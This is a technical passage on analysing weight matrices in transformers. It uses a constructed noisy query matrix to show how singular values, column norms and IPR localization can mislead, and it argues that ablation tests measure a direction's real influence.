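Consider a 1,024 by 1,024 query matrix filled with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1/32, with three additions:

- Channel 100 has a normalization gain of 4, and every other channel has a gain of 1.
- The weight from channel 200 to head dimension 7 is larger by 3.
- A pattern of strength 2 covers all the weights evenly, with random signs.

The stored matrix has outlier singular values of about 3.33 and 2.50. Folding in the gains adds a third outlier, at 4.13. An analyst who stopped here would report three learned directions.

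The columns for channels 100 and 200 have norms of about 4.0 and 3.2, and no other column has a norm much above 1.07. After a random rotation of the stream, the longest column has a norm of about 1.1. Row 7 has a norm of 3.2 before and after the rotation. The largest entry falls from about 96 standard deviations to 11, because the rotation spreads the large weight along its row.

The following table shows the localization of the singular vectors. A random direction would have an IPR of about 0.003.

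| Singular value | IPR, stream side | IPR, stream side after rotation | IPR, head side | Survives shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 0.87 | 0.003 | 0.003 | No |
| 3.33 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 2.50 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | No |

The first of the three directions reads one channel and spreads it over all the head dimensions. The second connects one channel to one head dimension through a single weight, so it is localized on both sides and survives shuffling. The third is low-rank structure in the usual sense, since it involves every channel about equally.

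Suppose the analyst then finds channel 100 among the ten longest columns in 20 of 24 layers, and channel 200 only in this one. Channel 100 probably has a special role throughout the model, while the large weight on channel 200 may matter only in this layer.

The example is easier than a real matrix because its noise is Gaussian and its singular values are well separated. In trained weights, one singular vector might combine a long column with a spread pattern, and its IPR would then fall between the values for a localized vector and a spread one. Rotation would still show how much of the localization depends on the stored axes, but it would not separate the column from the pattern.

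### Localized directions may have little effect

Localization shows that a direction lines up with a coordinate, but not that the coordinate has any effect, because the effect also depends on how large the input is, which the weights alone cannot show. In the invented matrix, the top singular term multiplies the stream's component along its right vector by 4.13. If the normalized stream always had a value near 0.01 in channel 100, the term would usually add only about 0.04 to the length of the query, even though it has the largest singular value and an IPR of 0.87.

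Real networks show the same separation. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed unusually large rows in BERT without a significant effect. Prakash and Martin found that the localization of their traps gave only a limited indication of which ones were harmful, and that the relationship varied between experiments.

Instead, they replaced each trap with a random vector, fed random inputs to the original and altered models, and measured how much the output distributions differed. Within a model, this score closely tracked the change in test accuracy. They call a trap "harmful" if replacing it either improves or reduces accuracy, so "influential" would be a better word. Replacing some traps reduced accuracy, so the model was still relying on them.

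A similar intervention could test whether alignment with a channel matters for the output. An analyst could remove a direction concentrated on one channel and, separately, a direction spread over many channels that contributes equally to the layer's output on real text. If the damage is about the same across many such pairs, a direction's strength explains its importance, and its alignment with a single channel adds little.
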